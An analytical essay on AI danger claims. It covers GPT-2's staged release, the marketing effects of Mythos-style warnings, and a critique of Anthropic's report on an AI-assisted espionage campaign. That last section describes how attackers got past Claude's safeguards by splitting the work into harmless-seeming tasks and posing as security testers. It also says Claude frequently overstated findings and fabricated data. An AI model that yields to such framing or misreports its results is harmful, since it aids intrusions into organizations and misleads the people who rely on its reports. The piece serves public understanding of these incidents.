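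OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute did show that misuse was possible. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and got ideologically consistent propaganda from each version. OpenAI also could not see what criminals or governments did with the model in private, though it knew that several governments had experimented with it.

### Later verdicts from people involved

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the company had been nervous because it wasn't sure how GPT-2 would affect society, but that "in retrospect that was a misplaced worry". He added that the episode led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive models and learning from how people use them.

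Clark writes that all the misuses on the 2019 list did happen, but mostly with much better models that came years later, and that by 2024 they had done less damage than he had expected. OpenAI also did not foresee what he considers the most disruptive use so far, people producing low-grade text to make money. He suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students' account somewhat supports this, since they aimed partly to show that OpenAI's strategy could not work.

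Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, defends the staged approach. In 2025 he objected to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which attributed the company's "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage wrote on X that none of the caution had rested on that belief. He said OpenAI had already been practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in stages and shared what it learned. Nolan reports that he also worried the company was now treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The 2019 announcement supports his account of the history, since it discusses publication norms and misuse but doesn't mention a sudden leap.

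Altman's remark does not settle whether OpenAI overstated the danger, because a reasonable warning can still turn out wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI had good evidence that GPT-2 wrote unusually coherent text, which supported its written claim that such models could help spammers and propagandists. But by withholding the model, OpenAI also implied that GPT-2 itself was dangerous enough for a delay to matter, and it had very little evidence for that. It could have gathered more before briefing the press by commissioning surveys like Kreps and McCain's, which needed only a few hundred people. OpenAI therefore mildly overstated the danger, and the headlines exaggerated it much further.

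The critics were right that others could build GPT-2, but they also misjudged it when they called it "nothing special." Clark recalls that OpenAI's staff were already thinking about the models they could get by making GPT-2 bigger. That approach led to GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

OpenAI's sincerity is harder to judge from what it gave up. The delay cost it few sales, because it did not offer developers paid access to its models until after 2019. But it lost goodwill among researchers, and it kept its promise to report back after six months. It also eventually let everyone test the full model, which a company that knew its claim was unfounded would have had reason to avoid.

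### What later releases took from GPT-2

Staged release became one of the standard options for publishing a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gives Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion as a later example. In 2022 Stability AI first let people use the model on its own servers and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days later. A staged release only works while the developer can keep the later stages secure, and even then the delay it provides may be short. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 by January 2026.

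From GPT-3 onward, OpenAI kept the weights of its main models closed and offered access through an online service, which let it watch for misuse directly. After two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

Developers also kept giving selected partners early access, although partners who publish unflattering results may fear being left out next time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that outside auditors would not depend on the goodwill of the company whose model they were testing.

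## How a danger finding advertises a model

OpenAI had little to sell when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were selling AI to businesses and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a reputation for powerful models was worth far more to them. Claiming that a model is dangerous can build that reputation because people tend to infer that a dangerous model is also useful. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) describes the inference that a technology powerful enough to end civilization should have no trouble with a customer's office email.

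Suppose a company announces that its model can hack into banks, and an insurer is deciding whether to buy the model to process claims. To treat the announcement as a reason to buy, the insurer has to assume that a model good at hacking is also good at processing claims, that the version on sale is as capable as the one in the announcement, and that the model will follow instructions.

Hacking skill carries over to some kinds of work better than others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of the companies that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's hacking skill came from general improvements in reasoning about code and working without help, rather than from training in hacking. A hacking result is therefore good evidence of programming skill. It is weaker evidence of skill at handling insurance claims, because a model can test at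 once whether an exploit works, but may not find out for months that it has misread a policy.

The model on sale may also be much weaker than the one in the news. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic then offered the public, scored 38.1. A business that came to Anthropic because of Mythos would usually have had to buy the weaker model.

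Whether the insurer trusts the model to follow instructions depends on where the danger comes from. A finding that criminals could do terrible things with the model makes it look capable, while a finding that the model may ignore its instructions gives the insurer a reason to keep it away from the customer database.

### What each audience would have to believe

Customers are only one of the groups a developer wants to impress.

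| Audience | What they have to believe | What they have to do for the company to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | The ability carries over to their own work, in a version they can buy and control | Buy the model, or pay more for it than for a rival's |
| Investors | The company is ahead, and can make money from its lead before rivals catch up | Pay more for its shares |
| Recruits | The most important work is happening at this company, and they can make it go better | Turn down offers from other employers |
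| Governments | The model matters to national security, and its maker understands it best | Consult the company, buy from it, or let it sell freely |

Some customers may also buy out of fear. After Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos for defensive work, the security company CrowdStrike received "a deluge of customer, prospect and partner inquiries." Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said the main question was whether the caller's organization was protected, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as 'Mythos moment' fails to cheer investors* (2026). But these inquiries went to CrowdStrike, not Anthropic, and CrowdStrike had encouraged them. On launch day, it said in *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that the model mattered for every enterprise, and it presented itself as a founding member of the project.

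A short lead is worth little to investors. A month after the Mythos launch, a source told Axios that OpenAI's competing model was roughly as capable (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

A researcher who fears AI may prefer an employer who admits to the same fear, but danger can also drive researchers away. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a post on X saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the warning had 142 million views on X and that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

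Governments can give a danger claim more authority than any advertisement can. Anthropic privately warned senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely, according to the investment firm Vontobel, which cites Axios. Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, then warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model, as Mosk recounts, and the governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open." Big banks are desirable customers for an AI company, and now their own regulators had told them about Anthropic's model. But officials who believe a warning may also restrict the product. The US government temporarily put Fable, Anthropic's later version of Mythos, on its export control list.

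### Where the critics disagree

Critics of danger claims blame different people for different things, though they often sound alike. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay aimed mainly at other critics. He objected to commentators who accept a company's inflated account of its technology and add only that the consequences will be awful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's example of Meta's "mind-control ray", the overblown claim that Meta can make people buy almost anything. A critic who warns the public about mind control is repeating what Meta would like its investors to believe. Thais cites Vinsel for a similar point, that both critics and developers describe AI in magical or superhuman language.

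Quanta Magazine (2026) puts more of the blame on the developers. Its example is a famous story from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The card left out the prompts and help that testers gave the model. Quanta suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy." Objecting to the omission is fair whatever OpenAI's motive, because a model that needs help at each step is less dangerous than one that thinks up the trick and carries it out alone.

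In Thomas Germain's BBC article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (April 2026), the linguist Emily Bender makes two complaints about AI companies' warnings. She says they are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Whether the first complaint is fair depends on the evidence for each claim. It was reasonable for GPT-4's CAPTCHA story but fits Mythos badly, since government testers confirmed that the model was unusually good at hacking.

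*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, is more about politics than sales. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about catastrophes that have not happened, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control their creations. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the executives' warning of extinction in September 2023 and pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months later. This sequence doesn't show that one caused the other, and a politician who took extinction seriously would have had some reason to want a stricter law.

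*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read headlines about its present harms, headlines about its benefits, or no headlines. The catastrophe headlines did not consistently make people care less about present harms, and participants worried more about those harms than about extinction throughout the experiments. Kayser-Bril could reply that he was writing about politicians and journalists, whom the experiments did not study.

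Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks the risks can be real and the talk of doom can still help sell the technology, "intentional or not." He doesn't accuse the companies of lying. His account is more plausible than one in which thousands of employees keep up a pretense.

### Altman's bomb shelter

In April 2026 Sam Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic was engaged in fear-based marketing. Anthropic was warning about Mythos while offering it to a few chosen organizations, which Altman likened to announcing that it had built a bomb and would sell people a shelter for $100 million. He also promised that OpenAI would lean toward broader releases, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026).

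The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage of the model, so at first it was giving the protection away. But free credit is also a standard way to win customers. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and a company that builds its security work around a model may well later pay for it.

On May 7, about two weeks after Altman's remarks appeared, OpenAI announced its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. This version of GPT-5.5 refused fewer security requests, and OpenAI offered it only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Techzine's *OpenAI prepares GPT-5.5-Cyber for trusted security researchers* described the company as following Mythos's example. OpenAI's partners included Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*,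 and both were already working with Anthropic.

OpenAI restricted access less than Anthropic did. The public could use the ordinary GPT-5.5, while Anthropic withheld Mythos altogether. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* notes that OpenAI had also opened an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers. Altman could therefore say that he objected to the degree of secrecy, but he could not easily call limiting a hacking model to trusted defenders a sign of marketing, because OpenAI had done this too.

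Altman was also accusing a competitor of something he had often done himself, and he lost nothing by doing so. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes his 2015 blog post, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote the post months before he co-founded OpenAI, when he had no model to advertise.

### What happened to security companies' shares

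Anthropic was a private company until November 2026, so it had no public share price to react to the Mythos warning. Shares in cybersecurity companies provide indirect evidence. In a draft blog post that leaked in late March, Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities." Fortune (2026) reported that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and five other security companies then fell between 5% and 11%.

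Investors sold shares in security companies because they feared that AI would take over the companies' work. They treated a warning about attackers as news of a competing product. Investors who expected only more cyberattacks should have bought the shares, because the companies' customers would need more protection. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Stephens thought Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security.

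However, a product launch with no warning attached had caused even larger falls in February, when Anthropic released a tool that finds flaws in code and suggests fixes. CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10% on the second day of selling, and Netskope and Tenable lost 12%, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). In March investors may have reacted to the claim that Mythos was far ahead rather than to the alarm around it. Other news may also have contributed. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1% on the day of the March sell-off, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*. Talk of AI-powered attacks had dominated that year's RSA security conference, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

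The official launch on April 7 had the opposite effect at first. CrowdStrike's stock had its best day in more than six months, and Palo Alto Networks also rose sharply. Both companies were partners in the project, although Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge* mentions that JPMorgan had also named Palo Alto its top pick among security companies. Two days later many security stocks fell again, and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* attributes the fall to that week's disclosures about Mythos. It is hard to see a stable effect of danger claims in these price movements.

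Over the rest of the year, security companies appear to have benefited from the fear. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) followed 13 of them from January 2. The group was down 19.8% at the end of March and 25.6% at its low in April, but up 64.4% by November 2, when the S&P 500 was up 10.0%. Privette thinks investors came to see that finding flaws is only part of the job, and that AI companies were creating more work for security teams. He cautions that the timing does not prove a cause. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks supplied 47.4 percentage points of the group's return, so the average is a poor guide to how the other eleven performed.

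Larger studies give no sign that alarm moves investors. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looked at 29 releases of leading models, most of which came without any special warning, and found that the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed around those dates. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined 31 companies around several Anthropic announcements early in the year. Around one event in February, trading in the technology vendors classed as most threatened roughly doubled, but so did trading in the comparison group, so something other than the threat to those vendors may have caused the increases.

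### Anthropic's valuation

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in a September 2025 funding round, a figure that *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) cites in its study of AI companies' share prices. The company went public on November 19, 2026, and was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The Mythos warning and much talk about catastrophe came between the two valuations, so someone who believes in fear-based marketing could cite the nearly tenfold gain as evidence.

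Sales growth explains the rise in Anthropic's valuation better than danger claims do. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Investors paid about 33 times annualized sales (quarterly revenue times four) in 2025 and about 26 times at the listing. If danger claims had made investors willing to pay more for each dollar of sales, that ratio might have risen. Young companies' ratios usually fall as they grow, though, so the figures could still hide a small premium. The warnings may also have brought in some of the sales, along with better models and many more uses for them.

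The order of events is also a problem for broader versions of the argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

Executives' behavior before the listing also doesn't fit the advertising theory neatly. Both Altman and Dario Amodei softened their warnings about job losses, although a company about to sell shares should have made its warnings more frightening if fear raised the share price. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) linked the change to the expected listings and to consumers' growing dislike of AI. Warnings about jobs are a special case, because employers may take what threatens workers as a promise of lower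 costs. In November Anthropic still told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for automated research. It may have wanted to impress them, but companies that sell shares also have a legal duty to disclose serious risks.

### Do people think a dangerous AI is a better one?

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from everything else that happened in 2026, but existing ones test only parts of the inference. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A later experiment with 4,800 Americans found an increase of 0.25. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

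So a few headlines can make AI seem slightly more dangerous. This doesn't show that they make it seem more useful, since someone can believe that AI might end the world and still doubt that it can do routine office work. The researchers also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and acknowledged that this wording might combine several different judgments.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) comes closer to showing that a message alone can change what people think a machine can do. People who watched a video presenting chatbots as companions believed more strongly than other participants that the models could have intentions or remember things. A second study with 604 people produced the same result. The video was friendly, however, and a frightening one might have a different effect.

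Research on advertising gives companies more reason to be careful. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* describes four experiments on advertising that presents AI as superior to people. The message made some consumers see AI as a threat to humanity, lowered their opinion of the brand and made them more inclined to boycott it. People with little anxiety about AI reacted neutrally. The ads contained boasts, not warnings, but if boasts put people off by reminding them of a threat, an explicit warning could easily do the same. Business buyers may be less anxious than the general public, or care more about results.

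Medicines offer another comparison, because people sometimes assume that a drug with strong side effects must be strong medicine. *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* tested the effect of displaying a drug's risks more or less prominently on its website. Its results for two drugs do not support the idea that danger makes a product look more effective. For an acid reflux drug, prominence made no difference to how well people expected it to work. For a blood pressure drug, people who saw the risks displayed less prominently expected it to work slightly better, on one of the measures.

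### When fear drives customers away

Airlines learned long ago not to advertise safety. Gioino (2026) recounts in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that by the 1930s their advertisements avoided mountains, night flights and maintenance work, because each might make a passenger think of a crash. Gioino argues that Amodei's warnings reassure engineers, business buyers and investors, who take them as a sign of diligence, but lead everyone else to associate AI with disaster. Anthropic's television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions", which Altman said he had taken for satire, showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted.

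Polls show that many Americans dislike or distrust AI. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, a sharp rise from the year before. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Neither poll shows that danger claims are responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases, and complains that social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is. People also have other reasons to object to AI, including nearby data centers and worries about work. They are still using AI more, so an unpopular company can still sell its products.

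The political risk may be greater than the risk to sales, because warnings that frighten bank executives also reach voters. After the viral warning in September, many members of Congress called for new AI rules, and Axios described AI companies' worst case as both parties rushing to slow or stop the technology before the election. The same month, when OpenAI and Anthropic voiced concerns about safety, shares in security companies rose while AI shares fell, according to Baystreet.ca's *Why Cybersecurity Stocks Soared, AI Soured*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had already asked AI leaders in April to tone down their rhetoric after several of them faced personal attacks, as Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*.

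## Anthropic's 2025 report on AI-run cyber espionage and the security industry's doubts

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies with little human help. Most claims that a model is dangerous rest on tests run by the company that made it, but this one was about events outside the laboratory. Many security specialists doubted it, partly because Anthropic held nearly all the evidence.

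### What Anthropic reported

According to Anthropic's 13-page report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying affected organizations. The attackers, whom Anthropic labeled GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

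The attackers built software that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Anthropic described the operation in six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
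| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems and looked for weak points | Reviewed the results before the attack went further |
| 3. Finding a way in | Found flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the use of the exploits |
| 4. Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and certificates, and tried them on other systems | Reviewed them and authorized access to sensitive systems |
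| 5. Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to steal |
| 6. Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the "tactical" work. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that AI had carried out largely without human intervention.

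Anthropic also admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Some passwords in its results didn't work, and some findings it labeled as important discoveries were public information, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic was less careful in the shorter summary on its website. It first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is roughly a thousand times slower and matches the full report. The summary also described Claude's overstatements as occasional, where the report called them frequent, and credited Claude with 80–90% of "the campaign" rather than 80–90% of the tactical work.

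Some journalists dropped further qualifications. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is among the most careful articles on the case, but it opens by saying that Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organizations. Anthropic had claimed that the group targeted about 30 and breached a handful.

### The missing indicators of compromise

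Security companies publish threat reports so that other organizations can find out whether the same attackers have reached them. The main tool is a list of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the attackers' server addresses, domain names, and file hashes (short codes calculated from a file that identify it). If a report lists a server address, a hospital can search its network records for it and learn within minutes whether any of its computers contacted that server.

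A typical report also matches the attackers' methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each hacking technique a standard code, so that defenders can check which techniques their own alarms would catch. In a November 16 critique quoted by the technology news site The Stack, an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn listed these elements, along with the tools used, details of any phishing emails, and recommendations. Such details also help outsiders check the report, because a company that finds the same traces in its own records can confirm that the attackers exist.

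Anthropic published none of these for GTG-1002. Djnn complained that little of the report was verifiable and that it left defenders with no way to recognize an AI agent in their networks. Kostas T, a security consultant, described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, an independent British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) includes a post in which he wrote that the lack of indicators strongly suggested Anthropic didn't want to be "called out". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

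Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in reply that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had chosen not to release them to the public.

This is a reasonable answer for organizations with such an agreement, though it doesn't help a hospital without one. Companies sometimes have good reason to share privately, since attackers can read a public list and abandon the servers on it. But Klein didn't name any recipient who could vouch for the evidence, so the public still had to rely on Anthropic's account.

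Beaumont's own argument suggests that defenders lost little. He also thought the effect on their work should be close to zero, because existing alarms would catch the attackers' open-source tools. If he was right, publishing hashes of those tools would have added almost nothing, although the server addresses could still have helped.

The missing indicators therefore made the report less useful and harder to check, but their absence is weak evidence that it was false. Publishing them also could not have settled the most disputed claim, because an indicator such as a server address in a victim's records can show that a break-in happened but not whether a person or an AI model planned it.

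A report that the security firm Volexity published in October 2025 had the opposite weakness. It gave indicators for a group that Volexity believed was using language models, but the firm had to infer the use of AI from the group's "nonsensical decisions", its pace and the variety of its campaigns, and it warned that no single piece of data could prove the point. Anthropic could see the attackers' conversations with Claude, so Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for more relevant evidence than indicators: prompts, code samples, and examples of where the model failed. She also credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. Anthropic could have published excerpts of the conversations with the victims' names and any dangerous code removed, which would have let outsiders judge how much of the decision-making was left to the model.

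### Ordinary tools and few successes

Beaumont also objected that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". According to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), many researchers compared AI's contribution to that of Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit. Such toolkits are useful, but these researchers thought they never made hackers much more capable or their attacks much more severe.

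Anthropic had described the tools in the same way. It wrote that the operation relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools, including network scanners and password crackers, and that the custom work went into connecting them. But it disagreed with its critics about whether the combination mattered, arguing that if attackers can do this with ordinary tools, many more groups will soon be able to.

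Metasploit is an imperfect comparison because a person has to choose each of its attacks and interpret the results. Tiffany Saade, a researcher on Cisco's AI defense team, told CyberScoop that Claude clearly gave the attackers speed and scale. She was less sure that this was enough for hackers to prefer language models, despite their errors, to other kinds of automation.

Ars Technica questioned the value of the automation when so few attacks succeeded, and asked whether human hackers would have broken into more of the 30 targets. Nobody knows, because there was no comparison group. A low success rate also matters less when attempts take little effort. Suppose a human team attacks five organizations in a month and breaks into two, while an AI-assisted team attacks 30 and breaks into four. The AI-assisted team has a much lower success rate but twice as many victims.

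### What the 80–90% measured

The most serious objection was to the 80–90% figure, because it concerned whether Anthropic's main claim was true. Anthropic didn't say what the figure was a percentage of, only that it had analyzed the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity.

Claude's share of the work depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic gave timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. By working time, Claude did between 86% and 99% of each job. But people made all the decisions to move from one stage to the next, which Anthropic put at perhaps four to six per campaign.

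The timings also leave out the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and that people had done it. Suppose the attackers spent 500 hours on the framework, and each of the 30 targets then took Claude 20 hours and the attackers two. Claude would have done 600 of the 660 hours spent on the attacks, or 91%, but only 52% of the 1,160 hours spent on the whole project. It could then be accurate to say that Claude did "80–90% of tactical operations" but misleading to say that it did "80–90% of the campaign".

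Anthropic argued that the speed of the requests "proves" the attackers used an autonomous model and were not just asking a chatbot for help. Nobody can type several requests per second, so software was sending them, but the speed doesn't show how far the attackers had scripted each step in advance. A password-guessing program also works faster than any person without doing any planning.

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the figure. He asked Ars Technica why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and hallucinations. But the figure measured how much of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded. Anthropic's account was roughly that Claude did nine-tenths of the work and did much of it badly.

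There was also independent evidence that models can do far more with a good framework than through a chat window. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* describes tests in which language models used a toolkit called Incalmo to attack ten simulated networks. The models took over five networks completely and four partially, but failed almost entirely without the toolkit. CyberScoop mentions that researchers at New York University had built a framework similar to GTG-1002's around a public version of ChatGPT and automated much of a ransomware attack. Tentler may have been comparing his own experience of AI assistants with a system built for a single purpose.

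Klein called the operation the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but conceded that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". A person reviewed Claude's reconnaissance before it began testing for weaknesses. Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. That estimate is easier to interpret than a percentage, but to show how much labor Claude saved, Anthropic would also have had to report how many people the attackers used.

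Outside defenders gave similar assessments. Jeff Sims, quoted by AI Risk Explorer, called the campaign "definitely an advancement" toward autonomous attackers but noted that people still controlled the key decisions. Arash Shaghaghi, a cybersecurity lecturer at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that AI hacking had not reached an inflection point, although "the ground is shifting fast".

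This evidence makes it plausible that Claude carried out most of the hands-on work in real break-ins, as Anthropic claimed in the full report. Anthropic mildly overstated this when it told the public that the attack happened "without substantial human intervention", since people built the framework, chose the targets and approved every escalation.

### The attribution to China

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the attackers worked for the Chinese state, but gave readers no evidence. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He added that there was more he could not disclose.

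The working hours are weak evidence, because they would also fit office workers elsewhere in the same time zone and an impostor could copy them. The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't assess it without the server addresses. The missing indicators hurt the report's credibility most on this point.

Some critics found the story odd. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Saade pointed out that a state-sponsored group could have used a private model, and that a large American company was likely to notice the activity. She suggested that the attackers may have wanted to be caught, to send a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that they wanted the best available tool and thought they could avoid being caught. OpenAI had also reported that hackers with suspected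 links to China used its models.

If the attribution is wrong and a skilled criminal gang ran the same framework, the operation would be equally good evidence of Claude's abilities. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an IAPS policy memo on the case, treats the use of AI as a notable development even though the operation's impact is unknown.

### Whether the report was an advertisement

Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff", though he also described AI as "a super boost". Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, noted that Anthropic had business reasons to highlight both the danger of such attacks and its ability to counter them. He also thought the company had given too little hard evidence about the tasks Claude performed and the human oversight involved for anyone to judge the claims.

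A frightening account of a product's power can advertise it, and the report ends by recommending Claude as a defense against such attacks. Anthropic asked why it should keep releasing models that people can misuse like this, and answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It advised security teams to experiment with AI and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively.

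But much of the report was embarrassing for Anthropic. It told business customers that spies had used Claude to steal from companies like theirs, that a simple cover story had got past its safeguards, and that Claude often exaggerated its results. A company interested only in publicity would probably have left out the exaggeration. Klein did not directly answer the charge that the report was marketing, but his remarks about the human work involved made the model sound less impressive, which is some evidence that he wasn't trying to sell it.

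The Stack brought up an earlier case that gave security specialists a reason to want proof of Anthropic's 2025 claims. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of information security, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan showed that the model had apparently invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix for it. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience.

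Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic did not call for such a law in the report, but it has since cited the case on a policy page as evidence that some serious risks of AI "are already here". LeCun also had a stake in the matter, because Meta had released the weights of its Llama models and rules against doing so would have hurt Meta.

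Other critics also had a reason to doubt that a model can replace experts in computer security, because they sell that expertise. Tentler runs a security company, and Kostas T and djnn work in the field. A researcher who has publicly dismissed AI hacking may also be reluctant to change his mind. Saade's employer, Cisco, sells protection against AI threats, which gives it a reason to take them seriously. These motives don't show that anyone on either side argued in bad faith, or how much of the work Claude did.

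### What Anthropic published in September 2026

Anthropic released a much longer threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, on September 10, 2026. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and its section on hacking alone is 37 pages long. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* called the report the company's most detailed account of misuse.

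For several of the new cases, Anthropic published the kind of evidence that critics had asked for in 2025. It listed indicators of compromise, including the attackers' internet addresses, and named the malware and many of the tools. It also connected one Russian espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that other organizations had already described. Anthropic noted that Microsoft had reported in July on the same method of attacking hotel guests, so readers could compare the two accounts.

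Anthropic also gave more detail about the attackers, placing one Chinese-speaking group in Changsha and identifying two members as university students, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The case partly answers The Grugq because it is another example of Chinese hackers choosing Claude, but it too relies on Anthropic's own account.

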